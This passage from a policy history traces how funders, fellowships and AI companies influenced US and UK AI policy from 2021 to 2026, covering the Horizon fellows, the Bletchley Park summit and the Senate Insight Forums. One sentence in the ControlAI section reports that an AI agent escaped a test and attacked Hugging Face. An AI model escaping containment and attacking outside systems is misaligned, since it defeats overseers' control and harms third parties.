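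Most alumni stay in the field. In its call for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, Horizon stated that all its alumni had gone on to full-time policy work, public service or graduate study. Their later work may matter more in the long run than anything they do as fellows. When an office hires a fellow, the outside funding ends, and the fellow becomes harder to trace to a donor.

Horizon's funding is harder to trace than its fellows. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had other donors by then, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. But it had spent $2.66 million in its first independent year, so the Good Ventures money could have covered about four years at that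 rate.

The largest gifts that Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists for 2024, based on tax filings, are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, and their filings do not reveal which client recommended a grant. Horizon states that it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of donors. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that it also turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing who the donors are.

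### AAAS, TechCongress and the AI companies

Open Philanthropy had modelled its programme partly on two older ones. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in Congress and federal agencies for about 50 years, mostly with money from the federal government, science foundations and non-profits. TechCongress, founded in 2015 by former congressional aide Travis Moore, places technologists in Congress. Moore had once needed help with a cybersecurity bill, found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions, and ended up asking a large technology company.

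AI companies began funding these fellowships in 2023. According to *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), the idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July, Mundie urged the head of AAAS to send AI specialists to Congress without waiting for the next year's class, and then asked friends at AI companies for money. By October, six fellows were working in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the funding. AAAS told Bordelon that the companies had no say in selecting or placing the fellows.

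| Programme | Fellows | Main funders | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAS, general programme | More than 270 in 2023 | Federal government, science foundations, non-profits | Congress and agencies |
| AAAS, AI group | 6 in 2023 | Five AI companies (about 35 per cent), foundations, non-profits, individuals | Five senators' offices and the Senate Banking Committee |
| TechCongress | Nearly 100 by late 2023 | Reid Hoffman at first; later the Knight and Ford foundations, among others | Congress |
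| Horizon | More than 80 by early 2026 | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures at first; later also large donor-advised funds | Think tanks, agencies and Congress |

Two of the senators who took AAAS fellows, Heinrich and the South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds, already had Horizon fellows. If a Horizon fellow in Heinrich's office is a sign of Moskovitz's influence, then the AAAS fellow there is a sign of influence by Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies had a more direct commercial interest than Moskovitz's, since a law on AI would determine whether their own products were regulated.

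TechCongress has gone furthest to avoid such conflicts. Moore told Bordelon that the program had stopped taking company money and is wary of applicants who want to work only on AI. Moore also argued that fellows who understand technology help an office stand up to lobbyists. The main weakness Moore described is turnover. About two-thirds of fellows want to stay in Congress, and just under a third manage to.

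The programmes also fund one another. Impala's grants-database profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, shows that Horizon gave $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Schmidt Futures had paid White House staff through the federation. Some of Moskovitz's money may therefore have reached fellows officially sponsored by other organisations, and a count by sponsor would miss them.

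### Politico's report of October 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was preparing AI legislation with Heinrich, Rounds and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Politico reported that each of these three colleagues had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for developers of advanced AI, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI that September.

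Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests, or draft bills or brief lawmakers where a funder might gain. Stretton saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and described the fellows as the AI industry's staffers. That description fits the company-funded AAAS group better than Horizon, whose link to the industry came through its donor's investments and earlier grants. When Bordelon reported on the AAAS group two months later, Stretton raised the same objection.

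David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to the lack of disclosure. He thought that paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby funding foreign-policy fellows through a supposedly independent foundation. The disclosure rules do have a gap, because they cover the sponsor but not its funders. The evidence that Open Philanthropy deliberately hid the link is weaker, since it had published the first grant and the names and hosts of all 15 fellows.

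Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who studies how AI systems fail, was more worried about the policies that might result. She argued that a focus on extinction would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She also expected experts funded by Open Philanthropy to push for licensing rules that only a few companies could afford to follow, which would entrench the leading ones. She considered the network far better funded and coordinated than the civil-rights groups on the other side.

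Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and leave smaller developers alone. The two companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it that June because it looked like "picking winners". Support for licensing therefore did not simply match the interests of Moskovitz's investments.

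Horizon and Open Philanthropy both told Politico that they did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Politico had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but did not ask for a particular worldview. The programme seems to have selected for interest in a subject and, judging by the first class, this let in people with quite different opinions. However, people who already worry about catastrophic risk are more likely to apply for a fellowship on the long-term effects of AI.

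Levine also said that Open Philanthropy played no active part in screening, training or placing the first fellows, because Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants. Zwetsloot gave the same account. The foundation's 2021 call gave it a larger formal role. It would pay some fellows directly through scholarship grants, and a fellowship could be extended only if both the foundation and the host agreed. The consultants may well have made every decision in practice, but the foundation kept the power to overrule some of those decisions.

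Zwetsloot said that the programme had no policy goals and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Several hosts described work with little bearing on the AI bills. Young's fellow was mostly occupied with a commission on biotechnology. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow, whom it later hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research. Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior staff. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan.

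Politico showed that Horizon's fellows had access to the offices writing AI legislation, but it did not trace any provision to a fellow. When Zwetsloot was asked that same autumn for highlights of the first year, he chose a fellow who had helped the health department run its programme of free Covid tests and masks.

In November 2025 the Washington Examiner found two profiles published by Horizon that mention export controls. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Many effective altruists favour such controls, as do most China hawks in Congress. According to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, one of its fellows also worked on export controls at House Foreign Affairs, so the committee evidently wanted help with the subject regardless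 of who funded the fellows.

The newspaper also cited Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Congress left the measure out of that year's final defence act.

### Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House

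One loan under the IPA is unusually well documented because the Washington Examiner obtained the paperwork under freedom-of-information law and reported on it in April 2026. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. During that time, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

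Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's work at the White House. Open Philanthropy had earlier funded the centre where Buchanan and Matheny worked together. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had strictly followed legal and ethics rules, and that nobody outside the White House gave him instructions. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The Washington Examiner connects the loan to Anthropic through chip export controls. Moskovitz funded CSET and invested in Anthropic in early 2021. Buchanan then helped design the controls, and the news site Semafor called him one of their "key architects". In 2025 Anthropic urged the new administration to keep them. The suspicion isn't absurd, because an American AI developer stands to gain from rules that hold back Chinese rivals.

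The timing is evidence against this, however. Buchanan discussed export controls on chip-making equipment in *The AI Triad*, a CSET paper published in August 2020, before Anthropic existed. The Commerce Department issued its main controls on China in October 2022, five months before Anthropic released its first chatbot, and extended them a year later. Anthropic's letter came later still and shows only that the company liked the result. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

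The newspaper adds that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports", but there were several such rules. The Commerce Department rescinded the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which it had published in January 2025, in President Biden's last days in office. That rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip sales to most of them. In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. That decision left in place the separate 2022 and 2023 controls on China, though the administration later let Nvidia sell China some chips that those controls had blocked.

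Buchanan's part in the China controls is the best evidence in this field that someone from a funded network helped shape a particular policy. How much he changed it is still unknown. The papers the newspaper obtained concern the terms of his employment. Establishing his effect on the rule would require drafts and memos from 2022.

### Senator Cruz's letters

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to several federal agencies about such loans in 2024. In passages quoted by the Washington Examiner, he raised "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. He also claimed that large AI companies were using these staff to advance an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration.

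The loans are a good reason to ask the first question. The second claim needs much more evidence, and the quoted passages include no example of a rule that a fellow shaped to favour a company. Cruz does accept that the government is short of expertise. Founders Pledge quotes him as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

The Washington Examiner mentions no reply from any agency, and Cruz's office did not respond when the newspaper asked for comment in 2026. As a member of the minority in 2024, Cruz could not compel an answer. The agencies could have answered fairly fully, because they hold the signed agreements for each loan and the successive drafts of their rules. Nobody could get the same information about Blumenthal's licensing plan, because freedom-of-information law does not apply to Congress and his office chose not to say what its fellow did.

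## Public warnings and the British government's turn to frontier AI, 2023

There are few public records of what outside experts did in congressional offices. Britain is easier to study because its government published a full statement of its AI policy in March 2023, just as the public warnings began, and a revised one in February 2024.

### The white paper and its respondents

On 29 March 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own sectors. It proposed no new regulator and, at first, no new law. The paper's examples of harm included biased credit scoring, deepfake pornography, home devices that record conversations, and AI-written disinformation. Catastrophic risk came up briefly, in a passage about a planned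 central team to monitor risks across the economy. That passage described the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, as "high impact but low probability".

Ministers thought it "premature" to write rules for foundation models, their term for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. But they suggested, and asked for views on, the idea that developers might one day have to report models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The spring's warnings came later, so they could not have introduced the idea of a compute threshold into this British policy text. The government had also announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to build British capability and help the country benefit from the technology.

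The consultation on the white paper closed on 21 June. Officials received 359 usable written submissions and met 364 people, according to the UK government's February 2024 response, which has the same title as the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Asked what the white paper had missed, "a few" respondents (the response's term for fewer than a tenth) mentioned existential risk. Others raised privacy, cyberattacks, election interference, human rights and competition. Many creative organisations sent near-identical letters about copyright.

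Respondents did want more done about general-purpose models, though mostly for other reasons. Many thought these models might need rules of their own. Of those who answered the questions on foundation models, nearly a quarter worried about who would be legally responsible when a model caused harm, and roughly a fifth worried about the data used to train them. Half thought compute was a poor basis for deciding which models to regulate. A few supported bans or moratoriums.

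The list of respondents names 207 people and organisations that used the online form, but none of those behind the 150 emailed submissions. Microsoft is on it, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not, so the list doesn't show whether they responded. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, is also missing, although it published its submission. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different regulation from other AI.

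Sunak announced an AI safety summit two weeks before the consultation closed, so the consultation cannot explain the government's change of course.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Date on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which most newspapers reported a week later |
| 29 March | Ministers publish the white paper |
| 24 April | Ministers give the Taskforce an initial £100 million |
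| 1 May | Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 18 June | Ministers name Ian Hogarth as chair of the Taskforce |
| 7 September | The renamed Frontier AI Taskforce announces its advisers |
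| 26 October | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park |

### The open letters and their funders

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Bengio signed on the day of the white paper, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded.

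The letter mixed the two agendas. Its drafters asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and among their sources they cited a paper on the dangers of language models that Gebru had co-written. Gebru and her co-authors rejected the letter within days, arguing that it drew attention to imagined future systems and away from what companies were already doing to people. (Researchers have since run experiments on whether such warnings do distract the public.)

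Most of the institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in a database run by a conservative research group. The institute took in only about $625,000 in new income in 2023, so it was relying on Buterin's gift when it ran the campaign. Open Philanthropy had given far less, about $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*.

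The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* states that Buterin has no part in the institute's decisions and that the institute takes no money from large technology companies or AGI developers. Buterin's later remarks make the first claim more believable. BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute* reported that in 2026 he said he was no longer closely aligned with the institute and objected to its move into political advocacy. He also said he had expected it to cash in at most $25 million of the coins, not the roughly $500 million it raised. The second claim does not cover personal investments, such as that of Jaan Tallinn, a director and past donor who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021.

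The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, relied much more on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records an award of $5.16 million in November 2022. The center received another $1.43 million in February 2023, listed in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, and $4.03 million in April. In November, the foundation described the center's work as research and field-building, and in the April notice, Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, it added "advocacy". The center published its statement in May.

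The $10.6 million from these three awards kept the center running, and the new wording indicates that the foundation knew it was paying partly for advocacy. Most of the money was for general support, however, so no specific part of it can be tied to the statement. The foundation was also preparing to end its support, and that October it made a final award of $1.87 million, which Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes as about a year's running costs.

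The statement's signatories urged the world, in a single sentence, to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the company network and the network concerned with catastrophic risk both backed the statement, it is hard to credit either one with the effect.

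Hinton's warning did not depend on either campaign group. He had helped invent the methods behind modern AI and had worked at Google for a decade. He said he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

### Sunak's change of course

The earliest clear sign of a change in official language is from 24 May. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak's office and the three company heads, records a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The Taskforce, whose job in March was to build capability and secure benefits, would now also develop approaches to AI safety for use internationally. Both changes came six days before the Center for AI Safety's statement, which therefore cannot have caused them.

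Company executives may have started to persuade Downing Street earlier. In *The silent coup*, a *New Statesman* investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, Dunn (2026) reported that Sunak's adviser Henry de Zoete arrived in 2022 and passed on a warning that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete, who had worked with Sam Altman in Silicon Valley, arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Altman later played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's voice, and Demis Hassabis briefed him on whether AI was an existential threat. Hinton warned Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart about machines that could talk crowds into violence.

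If these dates are right, the companies reached Downing Street before either open letter appeared. But the sources were recalling events three years later, and the best-known White House meeting with the heads of both companies took place in May 2023, so they may have dated some of these conversations too early. Officials' diaries and briefing notes could settle the order.

Dragos Tudorache, who was leading work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, instead credited the pause letter. He said that Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after it appeared, and that until then everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) quotes both him and Joe White, the British government's technology envoy to the United States, who said that Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating work in the G7 and other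 forums. Observers also thought Sunak needed a role for Britain after Brexit and wanted AI companies to invest there. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both opened offices in London.

### The Taskforce's advisers

Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, was a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups. In April 2023 he had called for a slower race towards "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay. In September the Taskforce named seven members of its advisory board. Three were officials from intelligence and national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, and one was a senior doctor. The others were Bengio, Paul Christiano and the investor Matt Clifford, who was also organising the summit as one of Sunak's two representatives. Two academics, Yarin Gal of Oxford and David Krueger of Cambridge, joined the Taskforce to lead research. Its first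 partners included the Center for AI Safety and the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded.

The Citizens, a campaigning journalism non-profit, investigated these appointments that autumn and described the group as "riddled with conflicts of interest". Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* published the findings, which concern four people:

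- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy, which he advised, made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, he shared a house with the foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, who later advised the Alignment Research Center.
- Krueger had received about $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism.
- Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors who included Hassabis and another co-founder of DeepMind.
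- Mila, Bengio's institute, had received $10 million from Google since 2016.

Christiano's position raises the most serious question, because he advised a government body that had taken on his own organisation as a partner. Open Philanthropy had given that organisation $1.25 million over two years. Krueger's grants are weaker evidence of a conflict, since such grants normally fund a university laboratory. They show that he shared his funders' interest in catastrophic risk, which he openly acknowledged. Clifford's and Bengio's links are to companies, which would have had reason to resist strict rules. The Citizens left the security officials and the doctor out of its findings, which makes the board look more uniform than it was.

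The government said Hogarth and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology were responsible for managing conflicts of interest, and that they had agreed on measures including the sale of his holdings in companies building foundation models. The Taskforce promised that every appointment would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts. The department did not answer when Byline Times asked what this meant in practice or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI.

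### Guests and protests at Bletchley Park

The summit programme for the first day had four round tables on risk, covering misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the effects of putting frontier AI into society. The last topic included bias, election disruption, crime, online safety and global inequality. Four more sessions covered what companies, governments, international bodies and scientists should do.

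The official list of participants included governments from every inhabited continent, about 40 companies and industry bodies, and a similar number of universities and civil-society groups. Open Philanthropy attended in its own name, as did the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, CLTR and the Alignment Research Center. So did AI Now, the Mozilla Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that works largely on AI's effects on people and society. Some of the critics may have been invited because of US Vice President Kamala Harris's office, which helped secure invitations for civil-society leaders, according to an anonymous source in ITPro Today. Deborah Raji and Alondra Nelson were among those expected to attend.

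On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak organised by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for public control of data. The signatories argued that the summit shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that ministers were concentrating on remote dangers while employers used algorithms to dismiss people and lenders used them to refuse loans. The government answered that the summit would bring together governments, companies, academics and civil society. The protesters had funded networks of their own. Member unions pay for the Trades Union Congress, and the Open Rights Group takes foundation grants as well as members' fees.

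Trade unions had far less of a place at Bletchley Park than AI companies did, though the guest list does not support a claim of total exclusion. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, mentions fairness, bias and privacy before "catastrophic" harm from frontier models. The practical agreements all concerned the most advanced systems. Several governments and companies agreed that states should help test new models before and after release, and Bengio took charge of an international report on the science of AI safety.

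### How much the warnings explain

There is good evidence for most of the steps linking funding to official text in the British case. The grants to both campaign groups are public. The Center for AI Safety became a partner of the Taskforce, and company heads met Sunak. Apart from the public letters, their advice is harder to establish because nobody has published a full account of the private briefings.

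The advice reached official texts. In his speech of 26 October, Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full. The UK government took up the pause letter's main demand only as a research question, saying in its consultation response that it planned to study whether it would ever be right to pause the development of specific systems, "as some have proposed".

Sunak's judgement of the danger had hardly changed since the white paper. He still called loss of control extreme and unlikely, but he was now prepared to hold a summit, create an institute and spend a large sum on it, which is the kind of change that agenda-setting describes. In *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar who writes on public procurement, saw "very little movement" in the response as a whole. That description fits his chief concern, how public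 bodies buy and use AI, but policy on general-purpose models moved further. Ministers now expected that every country would eventually need binding rules for developers of these models. They also suggested thresholds that combined compute with tests of capability, although half of the respondents had called compute inadequate. But they put off legislation until they understood the risks better.

It is unknown whether Britain would have turned to frontier AI without the funded groups. Ministers had written about the long-term risk of AGI as early as 2021, ChatGPT had alarmed people with no connection to any foundation, and Hinton would have made news without a campaign. As a rough comparison, the White House and the EU received the same warnings but responded differently. The White House's executive order that autumn gave much more space to bias and jobs, and the EU continued with a law it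 had begun years earlier. The letters alone therefore cannot explain Britain's choice. Britain probably chose differently because its prime minister was looking for a subject on which the country could lead and had advisers who already took the danger seriously.

The companies were also divided. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that the focus on safety was putting people off AI, while Hassabis publicly supported that focus. Anyone who claims that "Big Tech" imposed the summit's agenda has to explain why one of the largest companies wanted a different one.

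### The institute after the summit

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, research safety and share information with other governments. The institute is not a regulator, and ministers said it would never certify a model as safe. At first it depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

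Labour had won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 ministers had not introduced a bill. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its remit therefore still covered some present harms, but not discrimination, the main concern of many of the Bletchley protesters. On the same day the government signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services.

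The institute has outlasted the politics that produced it. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) reports that in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and describes this access as a strategic asset for Britain. Luke Cavanaugh was then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Nick Bostrom's institute and has received Open Philanthropy grants, so the praise comes partly from within the network.

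### Company access under Keir Starmer

Company leaders kept their access after the change of government but made a different case. In November 2024 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, brought Hassabis to a cabinet meeting. Hassabis, who had discussed AI with Sunak as a possible threat to humanity, told Starmer's ministers that it could bring economic growth and a faster, more productive government, Dunn reports. Simon Case, then the cabinet secretary, recalled "real enthusiasm" among the ministers, who had recently learned how hard their jobs were.

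Starmer had also been talking privately with Hassabis, Clifford and the former prime minister Tony Blair. Blair's institute, whose main funder is the foundation of Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison, estimated in 2024 that AI could save the government £37 billion a year. Kyle later spoke of a "£45bn jackpot". Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government adopted in January 2025 and gave £2 billion in that year's spending review.

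This chain is better documented than most from 2023, since it has a funder, a cabinet meeting, a written plan and a budget. Its last step is open to the same doubt, because Starmer's ministers had promised growth and better services with little money to spend, and they might have embraced AI without hearing from Hassabis. But Case recalled that the presentations made ministers think AI could solve their problem, which suggests that the presentations mattered.

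### ControlAI in Parliament

Campaigners concerned with catastrophic risk turned to members of Parliament. By July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers were backing a campaign by ControlAI, a group that lobbies against the development of superintelligence. They wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* in *Fortune* (Ahmed, 2026). Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, led the effort. She also wanted guardrails and, like many supporters of the industry, heavy investment in British AI.

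The signatures are good evidence that ControlAI reached lawmakers and won their public support. But the signatories make up fewer than a tenth of the members of the two houses, and signing does not commit them to vote for any particular law. The campaign also benefited that month when OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the same month and gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a place at cabinet meetings. Berger welcomed the decision, but nothing published so far connects it to her campaign. Burnham also had economic reasons to raise the post's status, and Narayan's first warning was that countries had little time to decide whether they would "shape AI or get shaped by it".

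## Senate hearings, RAND and the US executive order of 2023

While Sunak's ministers prepared for the Bletchley Park summit, the US Senate and the White House were also taking advice on frontier AI. Senators heard well over a hundred experts in public hearings and closed forums but passed no law on frontier models. The White House consulted mostly in private, and President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit.

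### Who testified

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and asked Congress to regulate his industry. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence of any company that broke its safety rules. He thought compute would be the easiest way to set that threshold, though perhaps not the best. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, disagreed and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

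The subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight between then and September 2024. Leach (2026) analysed all six in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, covering about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines by theme to look for beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up.

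Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the study's own witness table supports a weaker claim. It lists eight of the 21 purely as industry representatives. Another five had mixed or past ties to companies, among them Yoshua Bengio and Helen Toner of CSET, who had sat on OpenAI's board. The other eight were four academics, three media executives and a state official. Industry therefore had a majority only if at least three of the five mixed cases count as industry. The text also gives a figure of ten out of sixteen, which does not match the table. More strikingly, no witness represented a trade union or a civil-rights organisation.

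Leach found that executives and senators shared three beliefs. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman told the subcommittee that AI might one day help to cure cancer, though current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed a cancer cure among AI's productive uses without that qualification. Stuart Russell, an academic, gave the largest estimate, valuing human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more. The second belief was that nobody can stop AI. Nvidia's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Blumenthal doubted that any pause would happen. The third was that American companies defend American values when they build AI, especially against China.

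Leach argues that these beliefs made limits on the technology look impossible or unpatriotic and drew attention away from its present harms. The quotations show that senators and executives talked alike, but not that the senators learned to talk this way from the executives, since Leach gives examples rather than counts and does not compare them with what the senators had said before. Blumenthal also fits the argument poorly, because although he doubted that a pause would happen, by September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley were proposing licences for developers of advanced models. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are present harms.

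Only the first three hearings took place before Biden's order. Five of their nine witnesses were executives, from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. All three witnesses at the July hearing, Dario Amodei, Bengio and Russell, had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction two months earlier. Company executives and people worried about catastrophic risk thus had ready access to this subcommittee, and Amodei belonged to both groups.

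### Schumer's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought committee hearings were too slow for AI and organised nine private "Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023. Senators and their staff could attend, but according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, only the four hosts could ask questions. Schumer's co-hosts were Heinrich, Rounds and Young, all of whom had Horizon fellows in their offices.

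The first forum, on 13 September, was the most famous. Fortune (2023) counted almost two dozen guests, including civil-rights and labour leaders, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. *Bill Gates, CEOs of IBM and Palantir to Join Schumer's AI Forum* (Edgerton, 2023) also listed Jack Clark of Anthropic among those due to attend. Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023) reported that more than 60 senators came. Schumer announced afterwards that the guests agreed on a role for government in regulating AI. Later forums covered innovation, the workforce, high-impact uses, elections, privacy, copyright, long-term risk and national security.

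*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the guests at each forum. The first seven forums had 127 guests, of whom 13 came from trade unions. The last two, both on 6 December, had 38 guests, of whom two were union representatives. Unions made up about 9 per cent of the guests overall, a small share but larger than at Blumenthal's hearings or at Bletchley Park.

The eighth forum dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests included Bengio, Russell, the head of MIRI and senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with sceptics such as the investor Martin Casado and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. Janet Haven of Data & Society and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also took part. Schumer opened by asking each guest for a "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI. Russell told Miller that almost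 everyone who answered zero had a financial interest in AI. Others argued that work on discrimination and disinformation now would also reduce the long-term danger. Attendees recalled that when someone suggested talk of doom was a bid for regulatory capture, the group quickly rejected the idea.

In 2016, officials concluded that superintelligence should have little effect on policy. By 2023 the subject had clearly reached the agenda of the Senate majority leader, who spent a morning on it. The forums' best-documented effect on policy, however, was in national security, which he took up that afternoon.

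Most of the 21 guests that afternoon came from technology, defence or security organisations. Two came from civil-liberties groups and one from a union. Schumer mentioned China eight times in his short opening remarks and put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, who had also attended the first forum. Schmidt and most of the other industry guests asked for more government money for AI. When some urged the government to make "big bets", the union president Matthew Biggs replied that it needed strict oversight before spending billions.

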